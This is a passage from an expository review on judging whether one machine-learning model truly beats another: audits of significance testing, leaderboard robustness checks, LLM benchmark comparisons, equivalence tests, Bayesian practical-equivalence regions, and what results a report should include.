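Segmentation papers did better overall despite their smaller test sets. Each image gets a graded score based on many pixels, which carries more information than a single right or wrong answer.

The audit estimates that establishing a one-point lead in accuracy would take at least 4,000 images, and a lead of 0.01 in Dice score about 600. Even then, the Dice lead would be small, with a Cohen's d of only 0.05 given a standard deviation of 0.197.

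### Adding the variation between training runs

The audit's calculation covers only the choice of test images. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the variation that comes from training the same model with different random seeds. For segmentation, they changed the standard error of the gap to

SE² = SE²(test images) + δ_A² + δ_B²,

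where δ is the standard deviation of a method's score across seeds. They set δ to 0.01, or one percentage point, for both methods. For classification they varied the reported accuracies by the same amount.

The first term shrinks as the test set grows, but the other two do not. With unlimited images, the standard error is still √2 × 0.01, or 1.4 points. A one-point lead then has a 24% probability of being false, and a lead must reach about 2.3 points to bring that probability below 5%. Sanchez and colleagues found that, with the test sets they simulated, researchers need a lead of more than three points to be confident, and few of the audited papers had a lead that large.

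The value of δ is uncertain. It comes from studies that trained medical models repeatedly and found standard deviations between 0.002 and 0.024 on test sets of 16 to 188 images. With so few images, two runs can get different scores partly because they happen to fail on different images, and that part of the variation would shrink on a larger test set. Sanchez and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated the risk for large test sets.

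Averaging ten runs of each method would cut the 2.3 points to about 0.7. A hospital choosing between two finished models can ignore the variation between runs, since it will never use the models from other runs.

### Fields where tests are more common

Significance tests are more common in defect prediction, but many papers still lack them. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, examined 101 papers published between 2019 and 2023, chosen at random from an estimated 1,585. Two people read each paper. Significance tests appeared in 46 papers, and only 32 of the 83 papers where variation in the results was relevant reported it. The number of problems per paper did not fall over the five years.

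Of the 46 papers with tests, 18 did not correct for running many of them. The median number of tests was 24. If the models were equally good and the tests were independent, 24 tests would produce at least one false winner 71% of the time. One paper ran 704 tests, enough for about 35 false winners.

Shepperd, who had urged researchers in 2012 to report effect sizes, co-wrote the audit. Destefanis and colleagues say they value effect sizes above significance tests, but they limited the audit to faults that few people would dispute and did not count how many papers reported an effect size. The audit therefore provides no evidence on how often significant differences were trivial.

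Statistical testing has become more common in at least one area of machine learning. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 studies related to SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare class. The share of studies with no statistical test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. But 19 studies tested pairs of methods without correcting for multiple comparisons, even though they compared the new method with a median of six others. Only 24 of the 71 reported standard deviations. According to the review, researchers also ran the tests on the same data they had used to choose their settings. A method tuned on those data has an advantage that a small p-value does not remove.

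### Three checks on ten leaderboards

Many claims of superiority rest on an average over several tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten rankings from public leaderboards, covering language, speech, images, video, tables of data and time series. Eight of the rankings supplied their top 20 models, which form 190 pairs, and the other two supplied 14 models each, which form 91. For each pair, Oh applied three checks to the model with the better average:

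1. Its average lead, divided by the standard deviation of its leads on the individual tasks, is above 0.2.
2. It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
3. It keeps its lead if someone removes the fifth of the tasks that favour it most.

The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% to 75%.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Significant difference (Wilcoxon test) | Effect size of 0.2 or less | Failed at least one check |
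|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 75% | 23% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 49% | 22% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 9% | 30% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 64% | 26% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 36% | 22% | 54% |
| TabArena (two classes) | 30 | 44% | 28% | 61% |
| TabArena (several classes) | 8 | 7% | 44% | 59% |
| TabArena (numerical values) | 13 | 38% | 3% | 58% |
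| TSFM-Bench (forecasts, absolute error) | 72 | 58% | 29% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasts, squared error) | 72 | 65% | 55% | 75% |

An effect size of 0.2 means that the gap between two models is one fifth as large as the task-to-task variation, so Oh is mistaken in saying that such a gap "only slightly exceeds task-to-task variation". If the leads on individual tasks are normally distributed, a model with an effect size of 0.2 wins on about 58% of tasks.

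Under the same assumption, the second check requires an effect size of about 0.25 and the third about 0.35. The three checks therefore overlap more than Oh suggests, and the third is the strictest. It has the highest failure rate on eight of the ten leaderboards.

In the last row of the table, 65% of the pairs differ significantly and 55% have a negligible effect, so at least 20% must have a significant difference but a negligible effect. A tiny, consistent lead cannot explain this overlap. With 72 tasks, a paired t-test needs an effect size of about 0.23 to reach significance, so no pair at 0.2 or below would pass it. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so it can disagree with an average that a few enormous squared errors dominate. In 45% of the pairs in that row, the model with the better average won on no more than half of the tasks. Some of the significant results may even favour the model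 with the worse average.

The significance figures for forecasting are also overstated, because the test treats the 72 tasks as independent when they come from 18 data sets, each used for several forecasting periods.

### Narrow leads and wide leads

Oh found that the size of a lead does not determine whether it passes the three checks. For example, if one model leads another by 0.4 to 0.6 points on every one of ten tasks, its average lead is only about half a point, but it passes all three checks. If a second model leads its rival by 20 points on one task and trails by one point on each of the other nine, its average lead is 1.1 points, but it fails all three checks and would be behind without its best task.

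The effect-size check can miss a lead of the second kind. If a model leads on one task and ties on the rest, its effect size is 1/√k, where k is the number of tasks, however large the lead is. With fewer than 25 tasks, this is above 0.2 and the model passes. For the 13 data sets with numerical values in TabArena, 1/√13 is 0.28, the same as the average effect size Oh reports for them. The scores are errors in each data set's own units, so one data set with large numbers could easily dominate the average. That would explain why only 3% of those pairs fail the first check, while 47% fail the second and 55% fail the third.

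Comparisons fail most often among the top-ranked models, where researchers are most likely to claim a record. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models fail at least one check, compared with 20% among the top 60. Adding tasks does not enlarge an effect, and the share rose from 30% with seven tasks to 39% with all 57.

The checks do not show what share of published claims is wrong. Oh found that about 29% of the papers accepted at six large AI conferences in 2025 mention the "state of the art" in their abstracts, but did not apply the checks to those papers. Some of the abstracts may only say that a method was compared with the state of the art, without claiming to beat it. A failed check can also mean that two models are good at different tasks, in which case a user who needs only one of the tasks should look at the scores for that task.

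### Language-model leaderboards

Other studies test rankings of language models question by question. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) re-analyses two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. Two benchmarks of professional work, *Legal Research Bench* (2026) and *APEX-Accounting* (2026), include tests of their own rankings.

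| Source | Comparison | Standard | Pairs that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotawala | Five models on four benchmarks | 80% power for the observed gap | 11 of 40 |
| Kotawala | Neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro | 80% power for the observed gap | 4 of 9 |
| Chandrahas | Neighbours among nine models on MMLU | Significant after correction for 36 tests | 3 of 8 |
| Mandujano Reyes | All pairs of six models | Significant after correction for 15 tests | 12 of 15 |
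| *Legal Research Bench* | Neighbours among 13 models | Significant without correction | 10 of 12 |
| *APEX-Accounting* | All pairs of nine models | Significant after correction for 36 tests | 2 of 36 |

Kotawala's standard is stricter than statistical significance. A pair of models meets it if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time, which requires a test statistic of at least 2.8, or a p-value of about 0.005 or less. Some of the pairs that fell short were still significant at the usual threshold. For example, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, with p = 0.049. Among the 40 pairs, all seven gaps of up to two points fell short, as did four of the ten gaps between two and five points, but none of the 23 larger gaps did.

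The three non-significant gaps Chandrahas found were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, on 14,042 questions. The published table gives only total scores, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test and calls the count of three an upper bound. Each gap has an uncorrected p-value of roughly 0.02 or 0.03. The true count could well be zero, because all three gaps would be significant in a paired test, even after correction, if the models' scores are correlated at 0.5, which Wang found to be typical.

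In Mandujano Reyes's comparison, six models scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after. A mixed model, which also accounts for the subject of each question, left only two, because one p-value was 0.0034 and the cut-off was 0.0033. No model differed significantly from its neighbour in the ranking, but neighbours were less than two points apart and the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 3.6 points or more.

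Scoring methods help explain why the last two rows of the table differ so much, but the number of questions does not. *Legal Research Bench* has 413 questions and found no significant difference between the top two models, which were 2.9 points apart. *APEX-Accounting* has only about 160 tasks, yet it found gaps of 3.7 points significant. The legal benchmark marks each question as passed or failed, so the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 47 points. The accounting benchmark gives graded scores, and its reported confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 25 points. Many of its models were also further apart.

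### Significant gaps of about one point

The medical and defect-prediction audits and the SMOTE review concern the first fault, claiming superiority without an adequate test. Most of the language-model results do too, because they show which gaps a test would have failed to confirm. None of these studies defined in advance how large a gap must be to matter, so they cannot show how common the second fault is, where a gap is statistically significant but too small to matter. They do include some examples of significant gaps that are very small.

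The clearest example is at the top of the MMLU-Pro ranking, where two versions of a model called calme scored 73.0% and 71.9%. Their results differed on only 364 of the 12,032 questions, of which the newer version got 253 right and the older one 111. The p-value is about 10⁻¹³, but Cohen's d is only 0.03. The newer version would answer about 12 more questions correctly in every 1,000. That could be worth having if both versions cost the same to run, but not if switching took a month of work.

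Small gaps can also be more dependable than large ones. Further down the same ranking, one model leads the next by 6.6 points, a gap that about 430 questions would ordinarily be enough to detect. But the lead comes mostly from certain subjects. When Kotawala treated the exam's 14 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the number of questions needed rose to about 13,600, more than the exam contains, although the lead would still be significant at the 0.05 threshold. Another model leads its neighbour by only 0.9 points, but that lead is spread evenly over the subjects, so about 4,600 questions are enough with or without the adjustment. Someone who needs a model for exactly this mix of subjects can ignore the adjustment and accept the 6.6-point lead as measured.

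## How large must a difference be before one model should be preferred?

How large a difference must be depends on who will use the model, because the same difference can be valuable to one user and worthless to another. Researchers have proposed several ways to set the threshold, and these can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

Suppose language models A and B each answer the same 2,000 questions once. Both are right on 1,420 questions and both are wrong on 380. B alone is right on 120 and A alone on 80. A's accuracy is therefore 75% and B's is 77%, a gap of 2.0 percentage points. The question-by-question differences have a standard deviation of 31.6 points, so the standard error of the gap is 31.6/√2,000, or about 0.71 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, and the p-value is about 0.005.

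Shepperd and MacDonell used 0.2, Cohen's value for a small effect, as the threshold for judging whether improvements to effort models mattered. B's paired effect size is far smaller, at 2.0/31.6, or 0.06. Cliff's delta is 0.02, also negligible by the usual cut-offs. To reach a paired effect of 0.2, B would have to win about 162 of the 200 questions on which the models differ. Yet B makes 8% fewer mistakes than A (460 compared with 500). The conventional labels don't help decide whether that reduction is worth having, because they don't account for the consequences of a mistake or how often people will use the model.

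### A threshold based on costs and uses

A user can instead work out the smallest difference that matters, meaning the smallest gap, in natural units, that would change which model they choose. If a company already uses A, switching to B pays when the mistakes it prevents would have cost more than the switch:

smallest gap that matters = cost of switching / (number of uses × cost of one mistake).

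If switching costs $20,000, each wrong answer costs $20 in staff time, and the company expects 100,000 queries before it next replaces the model, the threshold is 20,000/(100,000 × 20) = 0.01, or one percentage point. With a million queries it would be a tenth of a point, and with 10,000, ten points. The calculation assumes that all mistakes cost the same and that the benchmark questions resemble the company's queries.

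With a one-point threshold, the data show that B is better but not that it is better by at least one point, because the interval from 0.6 to 3.4 includes smaller gaps. Testing on more questions could show whether the gap is large enough. If the true gap is two points and the models keep disagreeing on a tenth of the questions, about 2,000 questions give an 80% chance of showing that the gap is above zero, and about 7,800 give the same chance of showing that it is above one point.

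Switching is a reasonable bet for a company that has to choose today. Its best estimate is that B would save $40,000, twice the cost of switching, with a 95% interval from about $12,000 to $68,000. A published claim that B is worth switching to should meet a higher standard, because other people will rely on it.

Here is how some other results on 2,000 questions would compare with the same threshold.

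| Only B right | Only A right | Gap | 95% interval | p-value | Verdict with a one-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 | 3.0 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | 0.0001 | Better by enough to matter |
| 120 | 80 | 2.0 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.005 | Better, but perhaps not by enough |
| 13 | 3 | 0.5 points | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 | Better, but by too little to matter |
| 22 | 18 | 0.2 points | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.53 | Equivalent for this purpose |
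| 102 | 98 | 0.2 points | −1.2 to 1.6 | 0.78 | Inconclusive |

The last two rows have the same gap, and neither is significant. But the data rule out any difference that would matter when the models disagree on only 40 questions, and very little when they disagree on 200. Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, complains that finance researchers report both as "no effect". He calls the first a bounded null and the second a vacuous null.

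Tan also points out that a result can be informative in only one direction. If B had won by 105 questions to 95, the interval would run from −0.9 to 1.9 points. B could still be more than a point better, but not more than a point worse. That would be enough for a company that wanted B because it was cheaper. Statisticians call this non-inferiority, and Krishnamachari recommends showing it when claiming that a new method performs as well as an old one with less computation.

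### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test is badly suited to showing that two things are alike. *Model validation using equivalence tests* (2004) notes that if researchers check a model's predictions against measurements and accept the model unless they find a significant difference, they are more likely to accept it when their study has lower power. An equivalence test instead starts by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter, and looks for evidence against that assumption. Dolado, Otero and Harman (2013) introduced the method to their field in *Equivalence hypothesis testing in experimental software engineering*.

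Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, called two one-sided tests. For two models and a one-point margin, it works as follows:

1. Fix the margin before seeing the results.
2. Test whether the gap is above −1 point, using (gap + 1)/SE, where SE is the standard error of the gap.
3. Test whether the gap is below +1 point, using (gap − 1)/SE.
4. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests are significant at 0.05. In a large sample, the first statistic must be above 1.645 and the second below −1.645.

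An equivalence test can check whether two models' accuracies differ by less than a chosen margin, here one percentage point. Suppose that, on a test of 2,000 questions, 22 are answered correctly only by model B and 18 only by model A. B's lead is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.32, which puts it 3.8 standard errors above the lower limit of −1 point and 2.5 below the upper limit of +1, so the models pass as equivalent. If the counts are 120 and 80 instead, B's lead is 1.4 standard errors above the upper limit, and the models fail. The test assumes that the questions are independent and that the average difference is roughly normally distributed.

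Passing both tests is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely within the margin. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on one side. Krishnamachari's recipe uses the 95% interval, which is a little stricter.

Showing that two models are equivalent can take a lot of data. If they disagree on a tenth of 2,000 questions, the 90% interval for their difference in accuracy is about 2.3 points wide. That is too wide to fit between −1 and +1, so no result could show equivalence. The benchmark would need at least 2,700 questions before any result could, and about 8,600 for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the models are equally good.

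Psychologists often have no costs on which to base a margin, so Lakens suggests that they use the smallest effect their study has adequate power to detect. This is a poor way to set a margin for choosing between predictive models, because the margin depends on the size of the benchmark. It would be about 2.1 points in the 2,000-question example and wider on a smaller benchmark, though having less data does not make larger differences unimportant. Lakens accepts that such a margin does not show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone, and he would prefer margins based on theory or on costs and benefits.

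For replications, Lakens describes a margin based on the original study. In one experiment with 21 people per group, seeing organic food made people judge others more harshly, with a d of 0.81. A replication with 184 people found average judgements of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The margin was a d of 0.48, which the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. The replication passed the equivalence test with p = 0.004. (He converts 0.48 to 0.384 scale points, but his standard deviation of 0.894 gives 0.43, and using that figure makes the result slightly stronger.) This suggests that the original study was too small to detect any effect that may exist, though such an effect might still matter.

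Researchers can also find the narrowest margin at which two models would count as equivalent. This margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 0.7 points when B wins by 22 to 18 and 3.2 points when it wins by 120 to 80. Readers can compare this figure with their own margin. *Evaluation of estimation models using the Minimum Interval of Equivalence* (Dolado, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to effort models, using methods that range from linear regression to neural networks. Its seven data sets include all three from Shepperd and MacDonell's re-analysis.

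### The region of practical equivalence

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, prefer a Bayesian method, which gives the probability that a difference is large enough to matter. It has four steps:

1. Choose a region of practical equivalence. For classifiers, they use gaps of up to one percentage point of accuracy in either direction.
2. Choose a prior distribution for the gap and update it with the data.
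3. Add up the probability below, inside and above the region.
4. Accept whichever of the three has a probability above 95%. If none does, make no decision.

With a prior that treats all gaps as equally plausible, the results on the 2,000 questions give a 92% probability that B is better by more than a point and an 8% probability that the models are practically equivalent. The probability that A is better by more than a point is close to zero. Since 92% is below the 95% threshold, the comparison is undecided.

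The 95% threshold can come from an explicit judgement of how much worse a wrong decision is than no decision. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, it is 20 times as bad. Declaring B better, with a 0.08 probability of being wrong, would then have an expected loss of 20 × 0.08 = 1.6, against 1 for making no decision. If a wrong decision were only ten times as bad, the expected loss would be 0.8, and declaring B better would be the right choice.

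The 92% also depends on the prior. It would fall to 72% if earlier experience suggested that such models usually differ by no more than about a point (a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation one point).

Benavoli and colleagues tried the method on five classifiers and 54 data sets, which gave 540 comparisons. The correlation between cross-validation results cannot be estimated from the data, so they assumed that it equals the share of the data in each test set.

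| Ordinary significance test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 significant differences | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| 341 non-significant differences | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Unlike the leaderboard audits, this study set a threshold for how large a difference must be to matter. About 3% of the statistically significant differences were clearly below the threshold, and another 26% might have been. Of the 74 equivalent pairs, 40 were two versions of the same decision-tree method, so different methods were rarely shown to be equivalent. Most comparisons (318 of 540) ended without a decision because there was too little data.

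*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) also uses a limit of one percentage point, though it states that no limit is uniquely correct. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) likewise uses a "limit of practical irrelevance", below which a difference has no practical consequence. A fixed limit of one point is hard to defend for every task, because a fall in accuracy from 99% to 98% doubles the number of mistakes, while a fall from 60% to 59% hardly changes it.

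### Winning three runs out of four

The 2,000-question example compares two finished models. Researchers who develop training methods face a different choice, because a method produces a somewhat different model each time they run it. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose a rule for this case, based on the probability that one algorithm beats another in a single run. They recommend a threshold of 0.75 and the following steps:

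1. Train both algorithms at least 29 times. Each time, change the random seed and the split between training and test data, but use the same split for both algorithms.
2. Calculate the share of these pairs of runs in which the new algorithm scores higher.
3. Bootstrap the pairs to get a 95% interval for that share.
4. Prefer the new algorithm if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

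The number of runs comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test. If γ is the threshold and researchers accept a 5% risk of each kind of error, then

runs = [(1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5))]².

This gives 29 runs for a threshold of 0.75 and 181 for 0.6. But the Mann–Whitney test compares every run of one algorithm with every run of the other, whereas the rule uses less information because it counts only wins within matched pairs. With 29 pairs, an algorithm whose true win rate is 75% would pass about 83% of the time, not the intended 95%.

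The rule is also more lenient than it sounds, because it requires only that the data do not rule out a probability above 0.75. An algorithm that wins 20 of 29 pairs (69%) passes because its interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.86. Showing that the probability is above 0.75 would take about 26 wins.

The rule from Bouthillier and colleagues still works much better than comparing single runs. They simulated both approaches using the variation they had measured on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. Comparing single runs missed about 75% of the improvements that met their standard and raised false alarms about 10% of the time. Their rule, with 50 runs, missed about 30% and raised false alarms about 5% of the time.

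But a model can win most runs by a margin too small to be useful. In the earlier example, two image classifiers differ by only three images in 10,000, yet the better one would win about 98% of the time. The 0.75 rule measures how dependable an advantage is, so a user also needs a threshold for its size in natural units.

B does better on 60% of the 200 questions on which the models differ, but this figure should not be compared with 0.75, which is a share of training runs rather than questions. If B's true lead is two points, it would get the higher score on more than 99% of new sets of 2,000 similar questions. Bouthillier and colleagues say that their analysis does not apply to finished models, such as those a company buys access to, because the choice of test data is then the only remaining source of variation.

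### Do small gains add up?

One objection to any threshold is that a team could reject several small changes that together make a worthwhile improvement, as the two changes to analogy did in the 77-project data.

The gains add up only if they are real. Suppose a team tests changes that do nothing, each on a fresh set of 2,000 questions, and the old and new versions disagree on a tenth of the questions. About half the changes will appear to help, by an average of 0.56 points. If the team adopts ten of these, it will record a total gain of about 5.6 points without improving the model. This could happen in practice, since Bouthillier and colleagues found that the noise in their benchmarks was about as large as individual published improvements.

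Comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the mistake, because ten real gains of half a point would add up to a five-point gap, which is easy to detect. The team can adopt easy changes in the meantime without claiming that each one works.

Small gains can also add up over many uses, and a threshold based on costs already allows for this. For the company with a million queries, the threshold is a tenth of a point. The whole interval, from 0.6 to 3.4 points, is above that, so the same data show that switching to B is worthwhile.

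### Who chooses the threshold?

An author who has seen the results can choose a threshold that gives the verdict they want. With the interval from 0.6 to 3.4 points, they could call B's lead worthwhile by setting a threshold of half a point, or call the models equivalent by setting a margin of four points.

The choice of margin can matter even when nobody is trying to mislead. Williams's limit for practical equivalence, a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences, would be 3.2 points for the 2,000 questions. Using it instead of one point raises the probability that A and B are equivalent from 8% to about 95%. Lakens advises setting the margin in raw units if it should not depend on the spread of the data.

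Krishnamachari and Lakens both want researchers to fix the margin before they see the data. Tan suggests stating it, with its source, next to the description of the data, so that readers see it before the results. He answers the complaint that any threshold is subjective by arguing that researchers who read a non-significant result as "no effect" are already using one. They are assuming that every effect inside their interval is too small to matter, wherever the interval ends, and readers can't dispute that threshold unless it is stated.

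Publishing the interval for the difference lets readers apply their own threshold. This is a better safeguard than fixing a threshold early, because an author can still choose a convenient one in advance.

### Should researchers stop using significance tests?

Benavoli and colleagues want machine-learning researchers to abandon significance tests, partly because the hypothesis of no difference is almost never true. Others would replace the tests with estimates and confidence intervals, without adopting Bayesian methods.

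A common worry about intervals is that readers will only check whether they include zero, which amounts to a significance test. The choice of 95% is also arbitrary. One way to address both problems is to plot the intervals at every confidence level on one graph, called a confidence curve. For the 2,000 questions, the 50% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.5 points, the 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4 and the 99% interval from 0.2 to 3.8. The curve shows that gaps near two points fit the data best and that a gap of one point fits far better than a gap of zero.

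Lakens and Krishnamachari would keep significance tests alongside estimates. Lakens values the tests because they limit how often researchers make wrong claims in the long run, and he sees no conflict in reporting Bayesian results too.

The case for reporting both the p-value and the effect size seems stronger. A p-value takes up little space, and it helps a study that makes many comparisons limit how many models it wrongly declares better. Critics are right that a p-value cannot show whether a difference matters, which is a reason to report the size of the difference and its interval, with or without the p-value.

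### What a report should contain

If a report gives a few figures, readers can apply any of these standards except the 0.75 rule, which needs repeated training runs. For the 2,000 questions, the figures would be the following, plus the threshold if one was set.

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Difference in natural units | B is right on 77% of questions and A on 75%, a gap of 2.0 points |
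| Interval for the difference | 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.4 points |
| Spread across cases | Standard deviation of the paired differences 31.6 points; only B right on 120 questions, only A right on 80 |
| Number of cases and runs | 2,000 questions, one answer per question from one trained version of each model |
| Standardised measure and its denominator | 0.06, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences |
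| p-value | 0.005, from McNemar's test |
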